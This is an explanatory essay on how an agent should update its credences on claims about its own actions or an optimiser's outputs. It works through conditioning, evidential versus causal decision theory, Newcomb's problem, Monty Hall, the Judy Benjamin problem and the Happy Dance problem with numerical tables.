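# How to update on claims about what you or an optimiser will do

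## The kinds of claim and the tools for updating on them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of what an agent learns is about things outside it, such as the weather or the price of wheat, but some of it is about behaviour. The agent may learn that it will take a certain action, or that it would take that action in a situation it may never face. It may also learn that an optimiser (a system that selects its output because the output scores well on some objective) has produced a certain plan. All of this is evidence. For example, a driver whose route planner avoids a bridge has some reason to think the bridge is shut.

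How much evidence a claim provides, and about what, depends on details that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. "The planner avoids the bridge" might mean that it did so this morning, or that it would do so in heavy traffic, and only the claim about this morning is much evidence about this morning's traffic. Claims about your own choices are even harder to update on, because you are also the one who makes them true or false. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s, and the dispute continues in agent foundations, the study of how an idealised reasoner should work when it is part of the world it reasons about.

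### Worlds, credences and conditioning

A world is one complete way things might be. An agent that does not know which world it is in gives each one a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident it is that this world is the actual one. The agent's credence in a proposition is the sum of its credences in the worlds where the proposition is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. At any one time, an agent's credences must be non-negative and sum to one. When the agent learns evidence E, it must set its credence in every world where E is false to zero, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to one again. This is called conditioning, and the new credence in a hypothesis H is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero. If the agent thought one of the remaining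 worlds was twice as likely as another before learning E, it still does, because E is true in both and so gives no reason to favour either.

Suppose a lamp will turn red or green, and an agent will see the colour and then either press a button or not. The agent starts with no idea which colour will appear or what it will do, so it gives each of the four possible worlds a probability of 1/4.

| Lamp | Action | Credence at the start | After learning "I will press" |
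|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Press | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Red | Leave | 1/4 | 0 |
| Green | Press | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Green | Leave | 1/4 | 0 |

The credence in red stays at 1/2, because this agent thinks pressing is unrelated to the colour. An agent that tends to press on red might instead start with credences of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, from the top row down. The claim "I will press" removes the same two worlds, but now the credence in red rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Conditioning always works the same way, so the results differ only because the agents believed in different correlations before hearing the claim.

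The rule requires E to be all the evidence the agent has just received. Suppose a friend tells the agent that it will press, and the friend speaks up only when the lamp is going to be red. If the agent conditions only on "I will press", the probability of red stays at 1/2, as in the table above. But the agent has also learned that the friend spoke, and conditioning on that as well makes red certain.

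### Output claims and disposition claims

Most claims about what you or an optimiser will do are either output claims or disposition claims. "I will do A" and "the optimiser has produced strategy s" are output claims, which state what a system produces on the input that the actual world gives it. "If I saw O, I would do A" and "the optimiser would produce s if given problem p" are disposition claims, which state what a system would produce on a named input, whether or not that input ever occurs.

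*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, which helps show why the difference between output claims and disposition claims matters. The output depends on both the input and what the program does with it, so an output claim can give information about either, while a disposition claim is only about the program.

Suppose the input is a fair coin toss that the agent did not see, and the agent knows that the program prints 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Learning "it printed 1" makes heads certain. Learning "it would print 1 on heads" changes nothing, because the agent knew that already. If the agent instead thinks the program is equally likely to print 1 only on heads or only on tails, there are four equally likely worlds again. Learning "it printed 1" then leaves heads at 1/2, because either the toss was heads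 and the program prints 1 on heads, or the toss was tails and the program prints 1 on tails. Learning "it would print 1 on heads" now settles which program it is but also leaves heads at 1/2. The agent needs both claims to infer the toss. An output is therefore good evidence about a system's circumstances only to the extent that one knows how the system responds to them.

Disposition claims raise a difficulty that output claims do not. In the lamp example, the claim "if the lamp were red, I would press" is true in the world where the lamp is red and the agent presses, and false in the world where the lamp is red and the agent doesn't press. The table doesn't determine whether it is true in the two green worlds. If we read it as the material conditional "not red, or press", it is true in both. *Conditioning on Conditionals*, an online essay about this puzzle, points out that conditioning on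 this reading removes only the world where the lamp is red and the agent doesn't press, which lowers the credence in red from 1/2 to 1/3. That looks wrong, since how the agent would respond to a red lamp seems to have no bearing on the lamp's colour. The essay compares three ways of doing the update, which do not all agree.

Another remedy is to describe the worlds more fully. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies: always press, never press, press only on red, and press only on green. A world that specifies both the lamp's colour and the agent's policy settles every disposition claim, including claims about colours the lamp does not turn. *The Happy Dance Problem*, a companion essay, takes this approach and treats "if I saw O, I would do A" as a fact about the agent's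 code, true or false even where O never happens. The drawback, which the essay acknowledges, is that the agent now needs credences about how its policy correlates with everything else, and it is unclear where these should come from.

### Why an agent can be unsure what it will do

An agent inside the world can give a probability to its own action, because that action is one more fact about the world and the agent can reason about it as it does about other facts. This may seem odd because the textbook picture puts the agent outside the world, like someone playing a video game and working out which input leads to the best result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this player with an agent that is inside its environment and made of the same sort of parts.

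*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal model. In the model, an agent spreads its credence over "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to what the agent will perceive and do next. When the agent acts, it multiplies its credence in each universe by the probability that universe gave to the action, then divides by the credence-weighted average of those probabilities. This shifts its credence towards universes that gave the action a higher probability. The agent's own action can therefore be evidence about other agents, for instance when they share its design and so tend to act as it does in similar situations.

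An agent may not know which sort of agent it is. It can also know every line of its own program and still be unsure of its action, because it has not yet worked out what the program will do. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program still has to do the calculation to learn its output, but does not need to observe the outside world.

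Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digits of π. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and every true statement about the digits of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of each digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant note that, by the same reasoning, a perfect Bayesian that knows its own source code knows its own action. It therefore gives every other action credence zero, and working out what would follow from one of them means dividing zero by zero. This leads to puzzles such as the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by assuming that the agent gives nonzero credence to every possible course of events.

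For limited reasoners, Garrabrant and colleagues propose treating the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Their standard of good reasoning is, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits at those prices. They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that it assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n when it has no quick way to find the digit. They call the algorithm impractical because its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit. Their result still shows that credences about one's own uncomputed output can be orderly, which is all the rest of the theory requires of them.

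### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

An agent can use credences about its own acts in more than one way when choosing. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone has already made a reliable prediction of the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if they predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

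A predictor here is a part of the world whose state depends on a forecast of the agent's behaviour, and the opaque box is part of one because of its contents. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, stress that such problems arise even when the forecast is only sometimes right, and give 90% accuracy as an example. Suppose the forecast has that accuracy and an undecided agent assigns probability 1/2 to each act.

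| Prediction | Act | Payoff | Credence | After conditioning on taking one box | After intervening to take one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box | Both | $1,001,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | One box | $0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on each act in the ordinary way and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities; here dollars can stand for value. Conditioning on taking one box gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Conditioning on taking both gives 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%.

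Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. One way to make this exact is to treat the act as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its value is no evidence about its usual causes. In Soares and Fallenstein's description, the agent finds the node for its action on a causal graph, cuts the links from that node's causes, sets the node to the act under consideration, and traces the consequences forward. In Newcomb's problem the prediction came before the act, so if the agent's credence that the million is there starts at 0.5, it stays at 0.5 whichever act the agent considers. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the credence, so a CDT agent takes both.

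CDT has other formulations. Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting outcomes by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", and David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. In this problem they give the same answer. Meulemans and colleagues describe an EDT agent as updating its beliefs about which universe it is in on both its perceptions and the acts it is considering, and a CDT agent as updating on its perceptions alone. They build their own agents on EDT, partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate and partly because current predictive models in machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions.

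Philosophers still disagree about which act is right. Defenders of EDT think it matters that people who take one box end up richer. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that whatever is in the opaque box, the agent would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Some of them make a concession about dispositions, though not about outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before any prediction is made, because that disposition would bring about a favourable prediction, and still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational.

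An updateless agent compares whole policies using the credences it held before making an observation, then does what the best policy assigns to that observation. An ordinary agent conditions on the observation first and then compares acts. Updateless choice is central to the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The theory treats the agent as an algorithm that can access its own source code, receives all its memories and sense data as input, and must choose an output.

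In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent sees the same thing whatever the prediction was, so each policy amounts to a single act, and an updateless agent that conditions on policies takes one box, just as an EDT agent does. The two would choose differently if they could see into the opaque box. Being updateless determines which credences the agent uses, but not whether it conditions on a policy or intervenes on it; Soares and Fallenstein also discuss an updateless variant of CDT. For agents that act repeatedly, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural extensions of EDT but only one of CDT. The two versions of EDT differ in whether the agent conditions on its next act or on its whole policy.

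### The questions to ask of a claim

An agent that hears a claim about behaviour can work through six questions. The order matters because earlier answers change what later questions are about.

1. Whose behaviour is it? A route planner's choice of the bridge is better evidence of a clear road if the planner looks for short journeys than if it looks for toll revenue. The behaviour may also be the agent's own, or that of a copy.
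2. What does the claim say? It may be an output claim or a disposition claim, and a disposition claim needs its input stated. "I would press" is incomplete until someone adds "on red".
3. What is it correlated with? In the lamp example "I will press" moved the credence in red by nothing or by 0.3, depending entirely on the starting credences.
4. Is the act the agent's to choose? A finished act, or somebody else's, is a fact to condition on like any other. An act still open to the agent is also the thing it is trying to decide, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether the news it would carry should count in its favour.
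5. Does the claim affect the act? Someone told that they will press may press because of it, or may refuse out of contrariness. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an agent always does the opposite of what a predictor tells it, no predictor can both announce its forecast and be right.
6. How do the new credences enter the decision? The agent may condition on the act, intervene on it, or go back to its earlier credences and choose a policy. In Newcomb's problem two agents can share every number in the credence column and still take different numbers of boxes.

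## Turning a conditional claim into something to update on

When an agent hears "if the lamp is red, you will press", what it should infer depends on when the speaker would have kept quiet or said something else. The friend in the earlier example spoke up only when the lamp was going to be red, so the agent could infer from hearing the claim that the lamp would be red.

### What else the speaker might have said

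The Monty Hall puzzle shows how much this matters. A game show hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2. The contestant has seen that the car isn't behind door 3. Conditioning on that alone leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely, so there seems to be no reason to switch.

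But the host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick, and never the one with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 3 with some probability h.

| Car is behind | Credence at the start | Chance that the host opens door 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | h | h/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
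| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling the last column gives door 1 a probability of h/(1 + h), so the answer depends on how the host chooses, even though the contestant sees a goat behind door 3 in every case. A host who picks at random when he has a choice has h = 1/2, so the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/3 and switching wins two times in three. A host who opens door 3 whenever he can has h = 1, so doors 1 and 2 are equally likely to have the car. A host who opens door 3 only when he must has h = 0, so the car is certainly behind door 2.

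In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call a set of worlds that leaves out the speaker's rule a "naive" space. The "sophisticated" space also includes what the speaker would say in each world. They show that conditioning on a message's content in the naive space gives the same answer as conditioning on receiving the message in the sophisticated space exactly when the message is equally likely in every world where its content is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random.

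In the puzzle, the condition requires h = 1. But a host with h = 1 opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 opened and conditions on the content alone gives door 3 a probability of 1/2 when it certainly has the car. No rule the host could follow makes the simple method right for both of his possible messages. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the simple method is guaranteed to be right, whatever rule the speaker follows, only if no two possible messages can be true in the same world.

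Conditional claims overlap a lot. "If the lamp is red, you will press" and "if the lamp is green, you will press" can both be true, and a speaker may pick either. Suppose again that the four combinations of colour and action are equally likely, and that one of two friends says the sentence about red. The first friend has a record of both the colour and the action, and says the sentence unless the record is "red, leave". Hearing it should lower the credence in red to 1/3, because this friend would have kept quiet in one of the two red cases. The second friend has read the agent's program without looking at the lamp, and reports what the program does on red. This friend was just as likely to say the sentence if the lamp was green, so the credence in red stays at 1/2.

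### Three ways to condition on "if I see O, I do A"

Sometimes an agent has to update on a conditional claim that nobody has asserted. An updateless agent that follows EDT has to suppose "if I see O, I do A" without supposing O, because it judges its options by the credences it held before seeing anything. Scott Garrabrant's *Conditioning on Conditionals* looks for the new credences that satisfy this claim while staying as close as possible to the old ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

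This divergence is roughly the extra surprise, on average, of someone who relies on one set of credences when another set is correct. For each world, take the ratio of the two probabilities and then its logarithm, and average the results using the first set as weights:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)).

D(P||Q) is zero when P and Q agree, and it isn't symmetric. If P allows a world that Q rules out, D(P||Q) is infinite, because someone certain that a thing won't happen is infinitely surprised when it does. The same world adds nothing to D(Q||P).

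Let P be the old credences and Q the new ones. Garrabrant's definitions are:

1. Minimise D(Q||P) among the Q for which Q(A | O) = 1.
2. Minimise D(P||Q) among the Q for which Q(A | O) = x, then let x rise to 1.
3. Minimise D(P||Q) among the Q for which Q(O and not A) = x, then let x fall to 0.

Definitions 2 and 3 need a limit because D(P||Q) becomes infinite once Q rules out "O and not A".

In the lamp example, O is red, A is pressing, and the four worlds start at 1/4 each. Definition 1 sets the probability of "red, leave" to zero. D(Q||P) is then smallest, at 0.415 bits, when the other three worlds have probability 1/3 each. Keeping red at 1/2 would require giving "red, press" 1/2 and the other two worlds 1/4 each, which raises the divergence to 0.5 bits.

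For definition 2, let r be the new credence in red. "Red, press" has probability rx, "red, leave" has r(1 − x), and the green worlds share 1 − r. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, D(P||Q) splits into separate terms for r and x, and the terms in r are smallest when r equals the old credence in red, whatever x is. At x = 0.9 the four credences are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, and they approach 1/2, 0, 1/4 and 1/4 as x rises to 1.

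Definition 3 restricts the size of a single world but not the proportions within red. At x = 0.1, the other three worlds get 0.3 each, and in the limit they get 1/3 each.

| World | Before | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Definition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, press | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Red, leave | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, press | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Green, leave | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
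| Total for red | 1/2 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Definitions 1 and 3 always amount to conditioning on the material conditional. Definition 2 always moves all the probability of "O and not A" to "O and A". This leaves P(O) unchanged, and O is the antecedent (the "if" part) of the conditional, so it makes sense to call Definition 2 the fixed-antecedent rule.

All three definitions agree with ordinary conditioning when the agent learns an ordinary event. Garrabrant prefers definition 2. He objects to definition 1 because the distribution one is looking for usually goes second in the divergence. This is a fairly weak reason, since many people put it first when minimising. He argues more persuasively that definition 3 is the correct update on the event "O implies A", which is different from supposing A given O.

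One clear advantage of conditioning on the material conditional is that it treats "if the lamp is red, I press" and "if I leave, the lamp is green" alike, since both rule out the same world. The fixed-antecedent rule treats them differently, because given the second wording it holds the probability of leaving at 1/2 and lowers the probability of red to 1/4. The agent therefore has to decide what to hold fixed, and the sentence's grammar is a poor guide. When the claim is about the agent's own choice, there is good reason to hold the observation fixed, because the lamp changes colour before the agent responds.

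Ignoring this can lead to terrible decisions. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance of a fire, and is 90% sure that in a fire it would take the stairs rather than stay in its room. Its utility is 100 if there is no fire, 50 if it escapes a fire, and 0 if it stays in one. Conditioning on "not fire, or stairs" rules out staying in a fire, which had probability 0.05, and gives an expected utility of about 76. Conditioning on "not fire, or stay" rules out taking the stairs in a fire, which had probability 0.45. This lowers the credence in fire to 1/11 and raises expected utility to about 91, so the agent plans to stay in its room if there is a fire. The fixed-antecedent rule gives 75 for the stairs and 50 for staying.

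Garrabrant acknowledges a drawback of the rule. An agent that uses it can never treat its response as affecting what it observes, but the response does affect the observation in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

### Judy Benjamin

Philosophers had noticed the same drop decades earlier. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, borrowed a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games in an area split between her own Blue Army and the Red Army. Each half has a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four. Just before her radio dies, an officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters area.

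If Judy minimises D(Q||P), as in definition 1, she assigns probability 0.351 to Red Headquarters, 0.117 to Red Second Company and 0.532 to Blue. The officer said he didn't know which side's territory she is in, but she becomes more confident that she is among friends. Van Fraassen joked that this looked like wishful thinking. If the officer names 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue rises to about 0.58. As the number he names approaches 1, Blue approaches 2/3 and Red approaches 1/3, as in the lamp example.

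Grünwald and Halpern point out that the probability of Blue rises whenever the odds differ from even. This is a serious problem because an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, yet Judy could work out before the call that almost any message of this form would make her more confident of Blue. They cite a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that no sophisticated space reproduces these numbers by conditioning. Adam Grove and Halpern had already built a sophisticated space in which the probability of Blue stays at 1/2.

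The best argument for the drop appears in a footnote that van Fraassen added in press, crediting P. M. Williams. If the officer names a probability of exactly 1, Judy learns that she is not in Red Second Company, and conditioning on that gives Blue a probability of 2/3. A rule whose output changes smoothly with the officer's number must therefore raise Blue's probability somewhat before the number reaches 1. The argument is valid, but it assumes that Judy learns nothing else from the message when the number is 1.

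Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, question that assumption. They think Judy should adopt the 3-to-1 odds within Red, keep her other conditional credences, and leave her credence in Red at 1/2, since she has heard nothing relevant to it. Richard Bradley's rule, Adams conditioning, does all of this and gives 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. Douven and Romeijn show that minimising D(P||Q) gives the same result, so their answer is Garrabrant's definition 2 before he takes the limit.

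Douven and Romeijn don't think credence in the antecedent should always stay fixed. In one example, Kate thinks Henry may have robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. A police inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate sensibly becomes less confident that Henry was the robber. To cover such cases, they let the agent attach weights to propositions it is reluctant to revise. In their numerical example, an agent starts with credence 0.8 in the antecedent and 0.2 in the consequent (the "then" part), and learns that the odds are 50 to 1 for the consequent if the antecedent is true. Its credence in the antecedent falls to 0.48, 0.15 or 0.10 as its reluctance to revise the consequent grows. The weights largely determine the answer, and they accept that choosing the weights may be a matter of judgement.

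The dispute continues. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability*, defends the drop and says its opponents misapply independence assumptions. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, also prefers the approach that ends at 2/3 for Blue, but concedes it violates reflection, the principle that present credences should match expected future ones.

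### The case for the material conditional

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, give the fullest defence of conditioning on the material conditional. They separate what a conditional means from how to update on it. Someone who says "if you smoke, you'll get lung cancer" means that smoking raises the risk, so the listener shouldn't rule out smokers who stay healthy. But suppose a conditional does mean that B is certain given A. Then P(B | A) = 1, which is equivalent to "A and not B" having probability zero. The listener has learned an ordinary proposition, "not A, or B", and the usual arguments for conditioning apply. On their view, A should become less probable, because the listener has ruled out some of the ways for A to be true.

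This argument is hard to fault if the conditional is all the listener learns. But people who hear conditionals usually learn more, as Eva and colleagues themselves argue in reply to an example from Douven and Romeijn. In the example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel and to sit inside if it rains. Marian finds out that a wedding party has booked the inside area in case it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Sarah shouldn't conclude that rain is less likely.

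Suppose rain has probability 0.3, a booking has an independent probability of 0.1, and only rain and a booking together would stop the drinks. Conditioning on the material conditional removes the worlds with rain and no booking, which have a total probability of 0.27, so the probability of rain mistakenly falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. Eva and colleagues reply that Marian must have had a reason for what she said, so Sarah should also condition on there being something that would stop the drinks if it rained, which here is the booking. That leaves rain with a booking at 0.03 and no rain with a booking at 0.07, so the probability of rain is 0.3 again.

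The reply works by adding a fact to the worlds and conditioning on it. Once Sarah knows about the booking, she learns nothing more from the material conditional. This is much the same remedy as Grünwald and Halpern's, since Marian would have reported the booking whatever the weather was going to be.

Their treatment of a second example is less successful. Harry is surprised to see Sue buying a ski outfit. He also thinks she probably failed an exam. Then a friend tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her skiing, and Harry becomes more confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues answer that Harry should condition on the outfit as well, and that the two updates together can raise his credence that she passed. That is true, but in the story Harry has already seen the outfit, and his credence rises when he hears the conditional. Conditioning on the material conditional can't raise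 his credence that she passed, whatever his credences are by then.

Suppose the probability that Sue passed is 0.2, and the probability that her father promised her a trip for passing is 0.1, independently of whether she passed. She gets the trip if she passed and he promised it, and not otherwise. She buys an outfit with probability 0.9 if there is a trip and 0.05 if there isn't. Seeing the outfit raises Harry's credence that she passed from 0.2 to 0.40. Conditioning on "she failed, or there is a trip" then lowers it to 0.31. But the friend's remark was really about the father's promise, and conditioning on that instead raises Harry's credence from 0.40 to 0.82, which fits the story.

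For conditionals that are less than certain, Eva and colleagues recommend minimising D(P||Q), which leaves the antecedent's probability unchanged. Under their two recommendations, an agent that learns it is 99.9% likely to press on red keeps the probability of red at 1/2, while one that learns it is certain to press on red cuts it to 1/3. Williams's argument from continuity rules out that combination. One can restore continuity by letting the antecedent's probability drop in both cases or by leaving it unchanged in both. The weather and skiing examples favour leaving it unchanged, at least where the antecedent has nothing to do with what makes the conditional true.

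### Material conditionals in deliberation

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, defends the narrower claim that an agent weighing its options can read sentences such as "if I take this action, the outcome will be x" as "either I don't take this action, or the outcome will be x". He assumes that the agent thinks it might take any of the available actions, that its beliefs about its surroundings are the same whichever action it considers, and that it has no credences about what it will choose.

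In Bonanno's example, Bob wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel and doesn't know which of two taps is hot. The hot pipe leads to either the left or the right tap, and Bob turns one of them, so there are four possible worlds. We can test the proposal by giving these worlds equal credence, which Bonanno does not do, and letting Bob learn "if I turn the left tap, I will get hot water". Bob should then be certain that the hot pipe leads to the left tap. But conditioning on the material conditional removes only the world where he turns the left tap and gets cold water. It keeps the world where the hot pipe is on the right and he turns the right tap. He ends up only 2/3 sure that the hot pipe is on the left, and less likely to turn the left tap than before. The fixed-antecedent rule leaves him 3/4 sure, which is still too low.

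Bonanno avoids this result with his second assumption. If Bob thinks the hot pipe might be on the right when he considers turning the right tap, he must also think so when he considers turning the left. The claim rules this out for the left tap, so Bob must discard both worlds with the hot pipe on the right. He is then certain where the hot pipe is but still undecided about which tap to turn. The material conditional is enough here only because Bonanno also assumes independence.

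The proposal also stops working once Bob has decided. If he is sure he will turn the left tap, every material conditional that begins "if I turn the right tap" is true, whether it ends with "I will get hot water" or "I will get cold water". Bonanno recognises this and treats "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" as a restatement of what Bob believed before he chose. None of this supports conditioning on "if I see O, I do A" as a material conditional. Bonanno's conditionals run from an action to its outcome, and his framework has no credences over actions, so the antecedent has no probability that could fall.

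### Spotting the mistake

Vandenburgh's *Learning as Hypothesis Testing* considers someone who learns that if a fair die lands odd, it lands on 3. Conditioning on the material conditional gives 2, 3, 4 and 6 a chance of 1/4 each, which mistakenly lowers the chance of an odd number from 1/2 to 1/4. No fair six-sided die has those chances, because each number would need to be on one and a half faces. If someone repainted the 1 and the 5 as 3s, the claim would be true and the die would still land odd half the time.

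An agent whose credence in O falls after it learns "if I see O, I do A" should therefore be able to name a fact that explains the fall. Kate can, because she already doubted that Henry would shoot anyone. So can the agent whose friend checked the record and would have kept quiet about "red, leave". Sarah has only a wedding booking, which is no evidence about the weather. If rain now seems less likely to her, the only cause is that Marian's sentence began with "if it rains".

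## When a claim is about what one would do: dispositions and predictors

The fixed-antecedent rule leaves the probability of O unchanged when an agent supposes "if I see O, I do A". The rule works for the lamp, but not when somebody has examined how the agent would respond to O and used the answer to decide whether O happens. The agent can assign the same probabilities to what it will see and do in both cases, so it needs something besides those probabilities to tell the cases apart.

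### The Happy Dance problem

Abram Demski gives a test case in *The Happy Dance Problem* and credits the ideas mainly to Garrabrant. An agent may get a pile of money. If it does, it can choose to do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. The money is worth $1,000 without the dance and $900 with it. If there is no money, the agent has no choice and gets $0. Its credences are 0.5 for no money, 0.1 for money without a dance and 0.4 for money with a dance, so it expects to dance if it gets the money.

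The agent has to pick a policy before it finds out whether there is any money. Nothing in the story makes the money depend on dancing, so the agent should plan not to dance. But if it conditions on material conditionals, it plans to dance.

| Policy | P(money), material conditional | Expected value | P(money), fixed antecedent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance if there is money | 0.444 | $400 | 0.5 | $450 |
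| Don't dance if there is money | 0.167 | $166.67 | 0.5 | $500 |

"No money, or I dance" removes only the worlds with money and no dance, which had probability 0.1. "No money, or I don't dance" removes the worlds with money and a dance, which had probability 0.4 and were most of the worlds with money. Refusing to dance therefore looks like a way to lose the money, but only because the agent had expected to dance. The fixed-antecedent rule gives the right answer here.

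A reader of Demski's essay objected that an agent that reasons well will never dance, so it shouldn't have expected to. Demski conceded that this was a serious issue with the set-up, but better self-knowledge doesn't fix the material conditional. Let h be the agent's credence that it will dance if there is money. Under the material conditional, dancing is worth 900h/(1 + h) dollars and not dancing is worth 1,000(1 − h)/(2 − h) dollars, so the agent dances whenever h is above about 0.54. An agent that is sure it will dance therefore does, because it thinks not dancing would rule out every world with money. An agent that is sure it won't dance is also proved right, but it earns $50 more on average. One could tell the agent to choose the better of the two expectations, but Demski replies that comparing them already takes more than a probability distribution over acts and outcomes.

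### Adding the disposition to each world

Demski's remedy is to give each world a variable for what the agent's code does on the input "money", much as we specified the policy in the lamp example. The variable has to agree with what happens in that world, so if there is money and the code dances on "money", the agent dances.

The original credences assign 0.4 to worlds with money and a code that dances, and 0.1 to worlds with money and a code that doesn't. The remaining 0.5 goes to worlds without money, and the original credences don't determine how the agent should divide it between the two kinds of code. Here are two ways to divide it.

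| Money? | What the code does on "money" | Coin model | Predictor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Dances | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Yes | Doesn't dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No | Dances | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No | Doesn't dance | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the coin model, the code dances with probability 0.8 whether or not there is money. Conditioning on either disposition leaves the probability of money at 0.5, so dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. In the predictor model, the code dances with probability 0.5. The probability of money is 0.8 if the code dances and 0.2 if it doesn't, so dancing is worth 0.8 × $900 = $720 and not dancing is worth 0.2 × $1,000 = $200.

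The two models give the same frequency for each combination of money and dancing, so recording more cases wouldn't distinguish them. Probabilities over observations and acts therefore don't determine how to update on "if there is money, I dance". The update also requires r, the probability, given that there is no money, that the code would dance if there were. Dancing is worth 360/(0.4 + 0.5r) dollars and not dancing is worth 100/(0.6 − 0.5r) dollars, so dancing is better whenever r is below about 0.77. In the coin model r is 0.8, so even a weak correlation between the disposition and the money can change the decision.

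These formulas also show that the material conditional is wrong because no single model gives both of its values. Its value of $400 for dancing is correct if r = 1, and its value of $166.67 for not dancing is correct if r = 0. In effect, the agent assumes that its code would dance in every world without money when it evaluates dancing, and in none of them when it evaluates not dancing.

### Transparent Newcomb

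The predictor model describes an agent paid by someone who has tried to forecast its response. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a formula for such a predictor in an experiment on the ordinary Newcomb problem. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). That probability is α for an agent that always takes one box and 1 − α for an agent that never does.

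If we replace one-boxing with dancing and the predictor pays whenever it forecasts a dance, an accuracy of 0.8 gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the predictor model. At an accuracy of 0.5, the predictor is guessing, so the probability of getting the money is 0.5 under either policy, as in the coin model. At an accuracy of α, dancing is worth 900α dollars and not dancing is worth 1,000(1 − α) dollars, so dancing is better once the accuracy exceeds about 53%.

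With larger sums, this is the transparent Newcomb problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes it as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing the money there. Leaving the $1,000 in the other box corresponds to the embarrassing dance.

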